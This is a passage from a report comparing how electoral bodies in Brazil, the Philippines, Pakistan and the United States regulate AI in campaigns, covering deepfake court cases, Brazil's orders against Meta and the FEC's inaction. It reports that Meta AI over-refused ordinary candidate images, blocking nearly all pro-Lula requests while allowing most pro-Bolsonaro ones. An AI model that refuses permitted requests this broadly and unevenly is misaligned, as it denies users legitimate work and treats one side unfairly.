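Two other deepfake cases from 2024 ended sooner. In São Paulo state, a video falsely showed Donald Trump supporting a local coalition's candidate, and in Pernambuco someone posted a video on Instagram with an altered face and voice. TSE judges ruling alone upheld the findings against both videos, and the official gazette had published the decisions by 23 May 2025, about seven months after the voting. That is fast for a case that reaches a national court, but much too late to affect the election.

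### The 2026 caseload

By 1 October 2026, three days before the first round, Brazil's electoral courts had received 9,571 cases on disinformation and irregular digital propaganda, up from about 3,400 in the same period of 2022. *Processos sobre desinformação e propaganda digital triplicam nas eleições de 2026* (Spagnuolo, 2026) takes both figures from an analysis by the news site Núcleo. These cases rose from 4.1% to 11.4% of all electoral cases. The percentages imply that the total caseload hardly changed, at around 83,000 in 2022 and 84,000 in 2026, so the rise reflects a change in what people sue over rather than more lawsuits overall.

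The presidential campaigns of Lula and Flávio Bolsonaro went to the TSE nearly 1,000 times, starting on 16 August, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Lula e Flávio acionaram TSE quase mil vezes durante campanha, mostra levantamento* (2026). If nearly all of those filings came before the runoff on 25 October, the court received about 14 a day from these two campaigns alone.

There seem to be no published figures on how many of these cases concerned AI, how judges decided them, or how long complainants waited for a first order. The closest is the estimate that more than 50 pending cases could depend on the TSE's definition of a deepfake, or about 0.5% of 9,571. The true share is probably higher, because the estimate leaves out cases about missing labels and dates from a month before the larger count. Even so, most of the disputes appear to be about ordinary online propaganda, including promoted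 posts.

A rise in cases could mean that more campaigns broke the rules or that more of their rivals knew how to complain. It does show that Brazil has a way to find AI material, which election boards elsewhere struggle to do. Rival campaigns do much of the searching and have lawyers ready to file complaints. But a campaign has little reason to report an unlabelled video that doesn't hurt it, and a candidate for a state assembly may not be able to afford the lawyers.

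### How quickly judges acted

A case about an AI video of a football match shows how an emergency order works. Lindbergh Farias, a congressman allied with Lula, posted the video on Instagram on 13 June 2026. In it, "Lula's team" beat one that included Flávio Bolsonaro. The players looked like the real politicians, the caption linked the Bolsonaro family to organised crime, and there was no clear AI label. Flávio's Liberal Party complained to the TSE. By then the video had 30,600 views, and the account had about 727,000 followers.

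Justice André Mendonça gave Farias and Instagram 24 hours to remove the post, and barred Farias from reposting it without a label. He reasoned that satire and football metaphors are a normal part of politics, but that these images were realistic enough to confuse some viewers, especially people scrolling quickly through short clips. He refused the party's requests to block copies automatically, remove the content from other platforms and warn those platforms in advance, because such measures could restrict legitimate criticism or journalism.

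The full court confirmed the order on 14 August, 62 days after the video appeared (TSE, *Referendo na Medida Liminar na Representação nº 0601093-32.2026.6.00.0000*, 2026). An emergency order takes effect before the full court reviews it, so the 62 days did not delay the removal. The ruling does not give the date of Mendonça's first order, so the most important interval, between the video's appearance and that order, is unknown.

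Many posts get most of their views before a 24-hour deadline passes, even if the court rules instantly. The delay did less harm in this case because the first round was sixteen weeks away and Farias could put the video back up with a label. The same deadline would do little against a fake posted the night before a vote, when the court has to rely on its blackout.

The next table sets the few cases with known dates side by side.

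| Case | Emergency stage | Full court's decision | Distance from the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leitão's celebrity video, 2024 | None recorded in the ruling | Fine upheld on 8 May 2026 | 18 months after the runoff |
| Farias's football video, 2026 | Removal within 24 hours of the order | Order confirmed on 14 August | 51 days before the first round |
| Jair Bolsonaro convention video, 2026 | Urgent request by Lula's side | Request refused on 1 September, 38 days after the video | 33 days before the first round |
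| Meta's treatment of the two candidates, 2026 | Order on 15 October | Order upheld on 16 October, fine set on 10 November | Order 10 days before the runoff, fine 16 days after it |

Judges acted quickly when they agreed on the rule, but they took 38 days over the convention video because they disagreed about what counted as a deepfake. There was an early sign of that disagreement in the football case. Justice Floriano de Azevedo Marques backed the removal but wrote separately that the video broke the deepfake ban as well as the labelling rule, so in his view a label would not have made it legal. Less than three weeks later, he was in the minority on that question.

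### The orders against Meta

The largest AI-related case of the 2026 election was against Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Between the two rounds, Lula's coalition accused the company of limiting the reach of posts by the coalition and its supporters. The complaint also covered election ads bought by people not allowed to buy them, a network of 255 accounts that the coalition called inauthentic, and unlabeled AI material. The coalition had tested Meta AI, the company's assistant, and reported that the assistant refused to make images supporting Lula but produced similar ones for Flávio Bolsonaro.

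On 15 October, ten days before the runoff, Justice Marco Aurélio Bellizze ordered Meta to treat the two candidates equally. The full court unanimously backed him the next day, with a fine of 500,000 reais for each day of disobedience (Richter, 2026, *TSE decide manter ordem para Meta garantir isonomia a candidatos*). TSE's *Representação nº 0602746-69.2026.6.00.0000* (2026) sorts the seventeen orders into two groups. One group told Meta to stop practices such as reducing the distribution of posts about either candidate beyond what the law allows. The other told it to correct problems by checking 1,204 posts for AI labels, fixing the mechanism that labels synthetic content and applying one standard to both candidates in Meta AI.

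The court based these orders on a provision of its advertising rules that makes platforms responsible for protecting election integrity. It held that the orders concerned Meta's tools and did not interfere with what anyone said.

Meta's first account of its compliance did not satisfy Bellizze. It listed moderation measures using English terms and Pacific time, and did not separate what Meta had done on court orders from what it had done on its own initiative. Meta said about 70% was done on court orders, but nobody could check this. On the night of 18 October, Bellizze gave the company 24 hours to show, in Portuguese, that it had complied with eleven points of the order, or the daily fine would double. Macia (2026), in *Ministro do TSE dá 24 horas para Meta comprovar igualdade entre candidatos*, adds that Meta had to arrange a human review, within two hours, of any automated restriction on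 either candidate's advertising account.

### Why Meta AI treated the candidates differently

Meta's own data confirmed the difference that Lula's coalition had complained about. Before Meta made corrections, its assistant refused 98.1% of image requests relating to Lula and 24.7% of those supporting Flávio Bolsonaro (Macia (2026), in *TSE multa Meta em R$ 7,5 milhões por descumprir ordens sobre campanhas*).

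Meta said it had been trying to follow Brazil's electoral rules. Richter quotes the company as saying that it had temporarily stopped the assistant from recommending candidates or generating images of them, as the rules required. It had then taken further steps to block prompts that used only a candidate's first name and ballot number. Meta also told the court that its filters had affected both campaigns.

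That suggests the cause may have been innocent. Brazilians know the president as Lula, a name that a filter can easily match, while Flávio is a common first name that a filter might let through. If so, Meta applied a rule meant to keep AI neutral and produced a tool that worked for only one side. The TSE's rules allow AI systems to make ordinary images of candidates, so Meta seems to have blocked more than it had to, which mostly disadvantaged one candidate.

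Whatever the intent, this could have mattered, because supporters who can make campaign images for free will post more of them. For a time, one candidate's supporters had a free image generator while the other's had almost none. The size of the effect on what voters saw is unknown, since supporters could use other AI tools.

*Dois pesos e uma Meta* (Görgen, Santarém and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the TSE's speed in acting against a pro-Lula channel with Meta's slowness in correcting its AI tool. The comparison suggests a limit to the court's power. A platform can comply with an order against a named account by deleting one thing, but an order to make a filter neutral depends on engineers whose work the judges cannot see.

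### What the court could and could not establish

The judges reviewed Meta's performance order by order, and their findings were mixed.

| What Meta had to do | What the court found |
|---|---|
| Check the AI labels on 1,204 posts | Done |
| Lift mistaken restrictions on the Lula campaign's advertising account | Done |
| Deliver promotion that the campaign had bought but not received | Done |
| Investigate the 255 suspect accounts | Done late |
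| Suspend election ads from unauthorised buyers | Done late, with about a fifth of the entries in its report incomplete |
| Stop reducing the distribution of posts about the candidates | Partly done, with only general assurances as evidence |
| Apply the same standard to both candidates in Meta AI | Partly done |
| Correct the labelling of synthetic content | Not proven |
| Switch off paid promotion by the legal deadline | Not proven |
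| Report within 48 hours on the steps it had taken | Not done |

Some orders probably helped before the vote. Lula's campaign regained use of its advertising account and received the promotion it had paid for, and the court did not list either as late. The 48-hour report would have let the judges check compliance with the other orders in time to act, but Meta did not report in full until after the runoff.

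The court could not go further because of the procedure the coalition had used. Article 96 of Law 9.504 provides a quick route for complaints about propaganda. The accused has 48 hours to respond, and the judge should rule within the next 24. Because the process is so fast, the complainant has to bring proof that already shows the violation. Under this procedure, the court cannot appoint an expert to examine a platform's systems or let the two sides argue at length over technical evidence.

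The judges therefore worked from the documents in the file, including Meta's confidential ones. They did not have to accept Meta's claim that it had complied, and they could see that a report was late, written in English or missing entries. But they could not tell from documents whether Meta's ranking systems had held back posts about Lula. An expert inspection might have answered that, but probably not in the ten days between the order and the vote. Brazil's fast procedure works much better for a case about a single unlabelled video than for a dispute about an algorithm.

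### The fine

On 10 November, sixteen days after the runoff, the court unanimously fined Meta 7.5 million reais. The fine covers three days at 500,000 reais a day and six at 1 million. The judges held that the case still had a purpose after the election because it also concerned the consequences of disobeying the orders.

The court fined Meta for delay, incomplete compliance and a lack of transparency, but did not find that it had tried to help Flávio Bolsonaro. Bellizze wrote that proving intent would take strong evidence and a fuller procedure. The court also rejected the coalition's requests for a fine of 10 million reais and for a ruling that Meta had offended the dignity of the courts.

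Lula's lawyer, Angelo Longo Ferraro, told the judges that Meta called everything a mistake without explaining why the mistakes fell on one side. Meta called the accusations "false and unfounded" and said the outside studies behind them had ignored repeat views of the same video and differences between the campaigns' digital strategies. Richter (2026), in *TSE multa Meta em R$ 7,5 milhões por descumprir decisão nas eleições*, reports that the TSE will keep examining whether the company favoured a candidate, with no deadline for a decision.

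The fine was probably too small to worry Meta. It built up day by day, so the company knew the price of delay while the campaign was still running, which is an advantage over a penalty that a court sets afterwards. But Meta's revenue in 2024 was about $165 billion, or more than 7.5 million reais an hour. The TSE judged the fine proportionate to the company's means, but it seems low for a company deciding whether to put engineers on a problem in the last week of a foreign election.

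Outsiders will have trouble checking any of this because the judges kept Meta's technical documents on its algorithms secret. Lula's campaign may read the rest of the compliance file, but some of it only at the court's registry and without taking copies.

### Did campaigns label their AI material?

The evidence is too limited to tell whether the rules worked in either election. The TikTok study did not report on labels, and the court cases cover only posts that someone complained about. Farias, a well-known congressman, posted his realistic AI football video without a clear label more than two years after the labelling rule took effect, but one example is weak evidence about other campaigns.

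The court accepted that Meta had checked the 1,204 posts, but its published findings do not give the number that lacked labels. Even that number would not show how campaigns behaved in general, because Lula's coalition chose the posts and had a reason to pick ones that looked bad for its opponent.

The court ordered Meta to correct its labelling mechanism and found no proof that the company had done so. If the mechanism was faulty, some campaigns may have declared their AI use without a label appearing on the post. A researcher who found an unlabelled video from October 2026 could not be sure whether the campaign or the platform was at fault, unless the campaign had put its own notice inside the video.

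Better evidence would be easier to collect for television and radio, because broadcasters carry a limited and known set of ads. AP's *Brazil's electoral court sets new standards for AI deepfakes* (2026) put the number of 30-second ads at nearly 1,000, so two or three people could watch them all and record which used AI and which were labeled as using it.

The other source is the platforms that sell political promotion, which the TSE requires to provide a field where advertisers declare the use of AI. Those declarations would show how many campaigns admitted using AI in their paid posts, and a researcher could compare them with a sample checked by hand, as Bellingcat did in India. If the court made platforms publish the declarations, it could find out before the 2028 municipal elections whether its labelling rule is working.

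## Can other commissions write binding AI rules of their own?

Other commissions can write binding AI rules, but they cannot always punish people who break them. The Philippine Commission on Elections (Comelec) adopted detailed rules on campaign AI in September 2024, before the May 2025 midterm elections. Breaking them may be an election offence, but only a court can convict, and the commission does not appear to have penalised anyone over synthetic content.

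### What Resolution 11064 requires

The commission's chairman, George Garcia, first proposed banning AI from the 2025 campaign. In June 2024, the Legal Network for Truthful Elections, a group of election lawyers, replied that content rules in other countries had led to censorship and abuse, and recommended disclosure instead (Galaura, 2024, *COMELEC urged to regulate AI and deepfakes, not content*). At a forum in July, Oliver Xavier Reyes, who teaches law at the University of the Philippines, suggested regulating the platforms because that would not restrict the campaigns' own speech.

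The commission mostly took the lawyers' advice on AI. Comelec's *Guidelines on the Use of Social Media, Artificial Intelligence, and Internet Technologies* (2024), usually called Resolution 11064, lets campaigns use AI if they disclose it. The disclosure must describe the nature and extent of the manipulation. On an image, the disclosure's text must be at least as large as the largest text. A video needs a written and a spoken disclosure at the beginning and the end. Campaigns must also use watermarks or metadata that record when the file was made and how it has changed.

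The notice must also state that everyone depicted gave prior consent. A campaign cannot truthfully say that a rival agreed to appear in its attack ad, so this clause in effect forbids even labeled AI attack ads that show the opponent. It would also rule out new AI-generated speeches by dead politicians, unless someone could consent for them.

Candidates and parties must register their official accounts, websites, podcasts and blogs, and sign a notarised promise not to use AI for disinformation or accept foreign funding for their online campaigns. The commission publishes the approved list, so anyone can check whether a page belongs to a campaign. India's commission has no such register, which makes it harder to tell a party's own page from a supporter's.

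The resolution then lists acts that may be election offences if meant to spread false information about a candidate, a party or the electoral system. These include using bots and fake accounts, publishing AI material without the notice, and creating or spreading deepfakes, "cheapfakes" and "softfakes" (subtle edits to photos or videos).

The Task Force KKK sa Halalan enforces the rules. The commission created it in 2023 under another name, and KKK stands for the Filipino words for truth, honesty and justice. When the task force finds a possible breach, it preserves the evidence and issues a show-cause order, which requires the suspect to explain why the commission should not file a complaint. It can then file the complaint and ask the platform to take the post down. If the platform refuses, the task force can only refer the matter to another agency.

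### Where the power comes from

The Philippine constitution requires the election commission to enforce and administer election laws. During an election period, the commission may supervise media that operate under a government franchise or permit, so that candidates get equal opportunities. The Fair Elections Act, the country's main law on campaign advertising, allows election propaganda in any medium, subject to truth in advertising and the commission's supervision. Section 13 of the Act authorises the commission to write the detailed rules.

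The Philippine commission's power is delegated, like the Brazilian court's, but the Brazilian congress specifically ordered its court to regulate online campaigning. The Philippine commission relies instead on the words "any other medium", which seem enough to support requiring an AI label on a candidate's own material. The franchise clause is weaker support. A television station needs a franchise, which gives the commission power over it, but Facebook does not need one. The resolution classifies social media as mass media, but that cannot create a franchise.

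The offences have a less secure basis. The resolution ties them to Section 261(z)(11) of the Omnibus Election Code, which punishes people who spread "false and alarming reports" about ballot printing, postponement of the election, the moving of polling places or the general conduct of the vote, to disrupt the process or confuse voters. This would easily cover a video like the fake Connolly bulletin, which announced that the vote was cancelled, but not a deepfake of a rival taking a bribe, because that isn't about how the election is run and courts usually read criminal laws narrowly.

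Section 13 gave the commission a better option for unlabelled AI material. It also provides for complaints against people who break the rules made under the Fair Elections Act, so a missing label could be an offence without proof that the material was alarming. The resolution mentions section 13 in its preamble but does not base its list of offences on it.

### Did the rules police content?

Within weeks, critics began asking the commission to withdraw or clarify the resolution. Kontra Daya, an election watchdog, called it censorship and said its definition of "fake news" was broad enough to cover satire, parody and critical analysis. The Makabayan coalition of left-wing parties called the resolution overbroad. According to ABS-CBN News' *Comelec* (2024), Garcia replied on 3 November that the commission would not interfere with content at all. He also asked why radio, television and newspapers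 had to submit their advertising contracts while social media was unregulated.

Garcia's second point is a fair defence of registration and labels, which apply whatever the message is. The first point does not fit the text of the resolution, because nobody can decide that a post is fake news without judging its content, and the resolution defines misinformation to include false statements made with no intent to mislead.

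The critics did win a change to the registration rule, which originally also covered private individuals who ran pages mainly to promote or oppose a candidate. Garcia conceded that this was an overreach when he met Antonio Tinio, president of the Alliance of Concerned Teachers, on 12 November, according to Tinio's account in *Comelec amends rule on social media accounts registration*. The next day the commission adopted Resolution 11064-A, which limited registration to candidates, parties and their authorised representatives. It based the change on freedom of expression, according to the reasoning quoted in Patinio's *Comelec registration not required for private online accounts*.

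The amendment protected ordinary supporters, but it also let paid influencers stay off the register. *Comelec releases guidelines on AI use in 2025 polls* (Chi, 2024) reported researchers' finding that politicians could spend millions on influencers in 2022 without declaring it. A campaign in 2025 could therefore still reach voters through a hired influencer's unregistered account.

### Who registered

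Of the 43,033 people who had filed to run, only 31% registered social media accounts by the deadline of 13 December 2024 (Cabalza, 2024, *Only 31% of bets in 2025 polls register social media accounts*). Some of the others may have had no campaign account to register, since most of these candidates were running for local office.

National candidates had less excuse. Comelec's *In the Matter of the Evaluated Online Campaign Platform Registrations* (2025) shows where registrations stood on 7 February, four days before the national campaign began. Party-list groups, in the second column, compete for the House seats filled by proportional representation.

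| Status | Senate candidates | Party-list groups |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 29 | 81 |
| Partially compliant | 4 | 12 |
| Not compliant | 33 | 62 |
| Total | 66 | 155 |

These figures probably understate how many candidates were willing to register. The commission also counted candidates as non-compliant if they registered by email instead of through the online form, did not send paper copies, or supplied a link its staff could not open. Ten of the 29 compliant Senate candidates came from Makabayan, which had criticised the rules, according to Aning's *Comelec eyes shutdown of unregistered socmed campaigners* (2025).

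The commission told the partially compliant campaigns to complete their registration, and told the non-compliant ones to take down their pages or it would ask the platforms to do so. It published this decision on 14 February, three days into the campaign, and at least three Senate candidates said nobody had officially told them about it. It is unclear whether platforms removed any accounts as a result. The commission checked whether campaigns had filed their forms but does not seem to have counted how many labelled their AI material.

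### How quickly platforms responded

Accounts of the takedowns conflict. European Union observers reported that Meta approved 94% of the commission's 1,326 removal requests within 24 hours during the campaign, and that TikTok removed 4,100 posts for breaking its own policies between 7 May and the vote on 12 May (Chi (2025), *Disinformation had ‘limited impact’ on polls*). But in September 2025 Garcia told a congressional committee that platforms usually denied the commission's requests, and suggested that removals could take weeks or months. He said, "What may be illegal to us, may not be illegal to them" (Rasing (2025), *COMELEC Chairman Garcia laments lack of social media regulation in the PH*).

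The observers' figure is probably more reliable for the campaign itself, because it is a count, whereas Garcia was speaking at a budget hearing, where an agency has reason to stress its difficulties. He may also have been thinking of posts that broke Philippine rules but not Meta's, for which a commission most needs the power to order removal. The task force was preparing a report on what platforms had and had not taken down, which should help settle the matter.

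The government's technology department also complained about slow removals at a meeting with Meta on 2 May, ten days before the vote, according to *Meta takes down 'thousands' of fake accounts, pages* (2025). On election day the department said that the fastest removals now took one hour, GMA News reported in *DICT reports faster takedown of election disinformation on Meta platforms*. Even when the platform agrees to remove a post, a 24-hour response comes too late for most Facebook posts.

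The EU observers credited the commission and its 24 partner organisations with helping to limit disinformation, but also found less of it than they had expected. They warned that networks of fake accounts had become harder to detect because the accounts no longer post identical messages.

### The cases

The task force's first cybercrime complaint of the election did not involve AI. On 24 and 25 January 2025, Jeryll Harold Respicio, a lawyer running for vice mayor of a town in Isabela province, posted videos that supposedly showed how to hack the counting machines. The videos came down on 10 February, and the task force complained to Manila's prosecutors on 28 February, according to *Isabela vice mayoral bet faces rap over poll manipulation videos* (2025). Respicio said he had exposed a weakness, while Garcia said he had misunderstood the order in which the machines print and transmit results.

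Respicio won in May with 6,042 votes to his nearest rival's 5,456. The commission suspended his proclamation as winner because of a disqualification case it had filed itself (Visaya, 2025, *Comelec suspends proclamation of lawyer who can 'hack system'*). It later lifted the suspension. The commission was the target of the videos, the complainant and, at that stage, the judge, which raises a concern about fairness even if the videos were wrong.

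In April the commission used Resolution 11064 against four candidates in Masbate province over an emergency alert, sent to people's phones, that urged them to "Vote!" for the four. It gave the candidates five days to explain themselves (Argosino, 2025, *Masbate bets issued show cause orders over alert system use*). Sending a campaign ad as an extreme emergency alert is clearly an abuse, but the commission charged it as "fake news" when the message only listed candidates. The case makes Kontra Daya's warning about broad definitions look more reasonable.

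### The Supreme Court requires a conviction first

A third case made the offences less of a threat. In October 2024 a petitioner asked the commission to disqualify Edgar Erice, a candidate for Congress in Caloocan, under Section 261(z)(11), over statements about the 2025 election that the petitioner called unverified. Erice filed no answer (Supreme Court of the Philippines, *G.R. No. 277608*, 2025). The commission disqualified him, but the Supreme Court suspended that order, and he won the seat by almost 30,000 votes.

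The Court reversed the disqualification in a decision dated 8 July 2025 and released on 15 October (Manila Bulletin's *SC seals victory of Edgar Erice as Caloocan City congressman* (2025)). It held that the commission can disqualify a candidate for such an offence only after a competent court has found them guilty in a separate case, according to GMA News' *SC junks disqualification case vs. Edgar Erice*. The commission can still investigate and prosecute. Garcia welcomed the ruling as guidance and said a conviction, not the misinformation itself, would now be the basis for disqualification, GMA News reported.

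Erice's case did not involve AI, but Resolution 11064 relies on the same section of the code. So if a candidate posts a deepfake in the last week of a campaign, the commission can send a show-cause order with a five-day deadline and then prosecute, but the case is very unlikely to finish before the vote. The candidate may be well into a term of office before a conviction makes disqualification possible. But the ruling also protects candidates from a commission that might punish its critics, and the Respicio case suggests this protection is worth having.

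### Pakistan's proposal

In October 2026, Pakistan's election commission proposed adding AI rules to its 2023 codes of conduct for parties, the media and election observers, citing its constitutional duty to guard elections against corrupt practices. Parties would have to label images, video and audio that AI had generated or substantially altered, announce AI voices at the start of a robocall, and keep records of all their AI campaign material for the commission to inspect. India's advisory of October 2025 contains a similar duty to keep records.

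The deepfake ban covers false, derogatory or defamatory likenesses, voices or statements. It protects candidates and party leaders, but also judges, the armed forces and other state officials, Geo News reported. The media code's version also bans content "intended to ridicule" these people, according to The Express Tribune. A satirical cartoon of a general could therefore break an election rule even if it deceived nobody.

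Media organisations and platforms would have to promptly remove or relabel misleading or undisclosed AI material when the commission directs them to. Three state agencies would monitor the media and report to the commission. Press accounts of the draft mention no fine or disqualification for a party that breaks the code, so enforcement would depend on the commission's powers under existing election law.

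### Early rules and mid-campaign rules

The Pakistani commission invited comments until 20 November 2026. The next general election is not due until 2029, so the commission has time to narrow the ridicule clause. India's commission, by contrast, sent its first AI letter midway through the voting in 2024, when parties had already made much of their material and nobody could challenge the wording before it applied.

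The Philippine experience supports starting early. The commission consulted in July, adopted its rules in September, and amended them in November after hearing objections. The national campaign began in February. If the commission had issued the same text in March, it would have had to either enforce a registration rule that its own chairman reportedly considered excessive or change the rules during the campaign. Brazil's court narrowed its deepfake ban in September 2026, two weeks after campaigning began.

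But the commission prepared to enforce the rules much later than it wrote them. Its partner organisations signed their pledge of support on 28 February, according to UP Law Center's *Pledge to Combat Misinformation and Disinformation in the 2025 Elections* (2025), and its 24-hour monitoring centre opened on 5 May, a week before the vote. Early rules can also become outdated. Because AI tools are changing quickly, a code that Pakistan adopts in 2027 will probably need revision by 2029.

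The Philippine commission has since reused its rules. It required candidates in the Bangsamoro regional election, scheduled for 14 September 2026, to register their online platforms between 22 June and 24 July (Murcia, 2026, *Comelec orders BARMM bets to register official online campaign platforms*). Arizona State University's *Country Profile* reports that commissions in Bangladesh and the Maldives have drawn on the Philippine rules. Bangladesh put AI clauses in the code of conduct for its 2026 election. International IDEA prepared the profile mainly from interviews with the Philippine commission's own experts.

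### Who can impose the penalty

The Philippine commission has a constitutional mandate and an explicit power to make rules, but it can do less to a candidate than Brazil's electoral court can, mainly because the Brazilian body is a court. The Brazilian court can hear a complaint under its own rules, fine the campaign and order a platform to act. The other commissions depend on someone else for at least one of those steps.

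| Body | Form of its AI rules | Who can punish a candidate or party | Who can make a platform remove a post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil's electoral court | Binding resolutions | The electoral courts | The electoral courts, with fines for delay |
| Philippine commission | Binding resolution | A court, after the commission investigates and prosecutes | The commission can only ask |
| Pakistan's commission | Proposed changes to a code of conduct | Not clear from the proposal | The commission or a media regulator, under the proposal |
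| India's commission | Advisories | The commission, but it has never used its strongest sanction over AI | Courts and authorised officials, under the platform rules |

Combining these powers leaves few outside checks on a body that writes the rule, brings the case and decides it. A legislature could avoid much of that problem by letting a commission issue modest fines, subject to a quick appeal, while leaving disqualification to the courts. The power to order posts removed would also help. Garcia told the congressional committee that his commission, which the constitution charges with running fair elections, still had to plead with private companies to take posts down. In 2023 the House considered a bill on social media in elections, but two years later Garcia said the country still had no law regulating social media.

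## Why did the US Federal Election Commission decline to write an AI rule?

The US Federal Election Commission declined to write an AI rule in September 2024 mainly because most of its members thought Congress had not given them the power to write a broad one. They instead issued a short interpretive rule confirming that the existing ban on posing as another campaign applies regardless of the technology used. Seven months later, the commission had too few members to enforce any campaign law, and it still did when Americans voted in the 2026 midterms.

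### Fourteen months over one petition

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, asked the commission to make clear that the law against "fraudulent misrepresentation" covers deliberately deceptive AI content in campaign ads. On 22 June 2023 the commissioners deadlocked over whether to invite comments on the idea. Public Citizen filed a second petition on 13 July, and on 10 August the commission agreed to take comments. It received more than 2,000, including a joint submission from 52 members of Congress who wanted a rule, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Campaign Finance Policy* (2024).

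The requested rule was fairly modest. Under the wording quoted in the FEC's *Artificial Intelligence in Campaign Ads* (2024), a campaign would break the law only if it deliberately misrepresented a rival with false AI content without clearly disclosing that AI had made the content and that the events were not real.

On 19 September 2024, 47 days before the presidential election, the commission declined to start writing a rule. It reasoned that the statute was already "technology neutral" and that the commission could deal with particular technologies case by case. The interpretive rule it adopted the same day treats AI the same way as forged signatures and altered documents. But that rule "does not bind the Commission or any members of the general public", according to its full text in the FEC's *Fraudulent Misrepresentation of Campaign Authority* (2024).

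### Which deepfakes the law covers

The law, 52 U.S.C. 30124, has two parts. The first applies to candidates for federal office, their agents and the organisations they control. They may not fraudulently claim to be "speaking or writing or otherwise acting for or on behalf of" a rival candidate or party on a matter that damages that rival. In 2002 the commission interpreted "damaging" to mean intended to suppress the rival's votes. The second part applies to everyone, but only when they pose as a candidate or party to raise money.

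| Example | Does the law cover it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A Senate candidate's staff pose as a rival's campaign and use the rival's cloned voice to tell supporters to stay at home | Yes | A candidate's agents are impersonating a rival campaign |
| A fraudster clones a candidate's voice to ask for donations | Yes | The fundraising ban applies to anyone |
| A candidate's own ad shows a rival giving an invented speech, as Ken Paxton's did with James Talarico | Disputed | The sponsor does not claim to be the rival's campaign |
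| An outside group posts a fake video of a candidate | Almost certainly not, unless it raises money in the candidate's name | The group is not a candidate or a candidate's agent |

The last row covers some of the most conspicuous ads of 2026. Axios described a Citizens for Sanity ad in which an AI-generated Talarico wears a dress and sings a version of "Favorite Things". The National Republican Senatorial Committee, the party's Senate campaign arm, had already published a video of a synthetic Talarico reading out his old posts on X. PolitiFact noted that the footage was fake, though the posts were real. The first part of the law probably doesn't cover a party committee either, because no single candidate controls it.

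The law would have covered the Biden robocall only if the person behind it had been working for another candidate. It did not cover one of Public Citizen's own examples, a deepfake of the Chicago mayoral candidate Paul Vallas, because federal campaign rules do not apply to mayoral races.

The main dispute was over the third row. Public Citizen argued that someone who falsely attributes words to a rival is speaking "for" that rival. The Republican National Committee replied that the law bans impersonating a campaign, not deceiving voters in general. The Regulatory Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Campaigns* describes an example both sides used: Ron DeSantis's presidential campaign shared AI images of Donald Trump hugging Anthony Fauci, a former government health official. The Republican committee argued that this was lawful because DeSantis's campaign had not claimed to act for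 Trump.

The Republican reading fits the hug images better, since nobody in them is speaking. Public Citizen has a stronger case when the fake is a realistic speech and viewers cannot easily tell who paid for it. The interpretive rule does not settle the matter, but its test is whether someone "fraudulently holds himself or herself out" as acting for a rival. That seems closer to the Republican reading, because most attack ads name their real sponsor.

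### The commissioners' reasons

Sean Cooksey, the Republican who chaired the commission, argued that a rule would probably exceed its authority and that it had too little experience with AI to write general rules. On the question of authority, he pointed to the bills on deceptive AI then before Congress. Those bills are weak evidence of what existing law covers, since legislators often propose bills to clarify a law as well as to extend it, and 52 members of Congress had asked the commission to act under existing law.

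Ellen Weintraub, the Democratic vice chair, accepted that the statute was limited but thought the commission could have explained, within those limits, how to recognise misrepresentation, whether a label was a defence and whether a deepfake had to be "deliberately deceptive". She said the commission could have had a rule in place before the November 2024 election if it had moved faster.

Outside groups also disagreed about how a rule would affect free speech. The Institute for Free Speech, an advocacy group, warned that officials could not reliably separate misrepresentation from parody, and that judging whether the Fauci hug was meant to damage Trump required too much context. The Campaign Legal Center and Protect Democracy, which supported a rule, argued that a ban on fraud would strengthen free-speech values.

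Two Democratic commissioners negotiated the interpretive rule with two Republicans, Allen Dickerson and Trey Trainor, and presented it as a bipartisan step. The two Democrats, Lindenbaum and Broussard (2024), called it "a small piece of the puzzle" in *Statement of Commissioners Dara Lindenbaum and Shana M. Broussard on Interpretive Rule* and looked to Congress and the states for the rest. They thought a candidate's campaign might obey a labelling rule but doubted that a foreign actor or other "rogue actor" would.

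Public Citizen was scathing. In its *FEC’s Spineless ‘Compromise’ Proposal Leaves U.S. Elections Vulnerable*, co-president Robert Weissman said the draft resolved "a question that was never in doubt". He had a point, because nobody had seriously argued that using a computer makes fraud legal. But the refusal probably mattered less than Weissman implied. Even supporters of the petition acknowledged that the first part of the law applies only to candidates and their agents, so the rule they wanted could have covered Paxton's ad but not those from Citizens for Sanity.

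### Six members and four votes

The commission needs four of its six votes to make any significant decision, and no party can hold more than three seats. This prevents one party from using the regulator against the other, but it also means that a tied vote changes nothing. In Brazil, seven judges split four to three over the definition of a deepfake, which settled the definition that day. A similar partisan or legal split on a full US commission would be three to three and produce no decision.

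The interpretive rule was therefore about as much as four commissioners could agree on. The Congressional Research Service warned that even if Congress told the commission to write rules, the commissioners might again fail to find four votes unless the law gave them further guidance.

The growth of AI ads may have made agreement harder, because a labelling rule would need at least one Republican vote and most of the AI ads in 2026 came from the Republican side. Commissioners do sometimes cross party lines, as they did in the 2024 deal, but that deal imposed no new duties.

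### Nineteen months without a quorum

The commission also needs four members present to make such decisions. In 2025 President Trump fired Weintraub and two Republican commissioners resigned. Dickerson's departure on 30 April left three of the six seats empty, according to the LobbyComply Blog. The commission has had only two members, Shana Broussard and Dara Lindenbaum, since Trainor left in October 2025 to run for Congress.

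The Congressional Research Service explains that without a quorum the commission cannot hold hearings, issue rules or enforce the law, although the Justice Department can still bring criminal cases. In an April 2026 court filing, the FEC (2026) said it could not authorise its lawyers to defend a lawsuit. CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day* (2026) reports that a Republican and a Democratic congressman asked the commission for help over AI chatbots that July, and that the commission could not enforce the law.

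This undid the plan to handle AI case by case. The commission had seven months to apply its interpretive rule to a real deepfake, but it is not publicly known to have decided any complaint about one. For the next nineteen months it could not decide any. The legal meaning of "for or on behalf of" is therefore as uncertain for AI ads as it was when Public Citizen first asked.

Greenwood (2026), in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*, reports that the commission has a backlog of more than 300 enforcement matters, about a third of them close to the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties. A complaint about a deepfake from the 2026 campaign would not reach that limit until 2031, so the commission could still penalise the sponsor, but only long after the winner took office.

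Trump nominated two Republicans, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, in February 2026. Democratic senators objected that he had nominated no Democrat, and wrote that this added to fears he would interfere with open matters about his own campaign (Office of Senator Padilla, *Padilla, Schumer, Colleagues Blast Trump for Nominating Only Republican Commissioners*). Broussard, by then the chair, mostly wanted a working agency. "Optimally, the Commission should have six commissioners, but we'll take four," she wrote in her *Statement on One Year Without Quorum* (2026).

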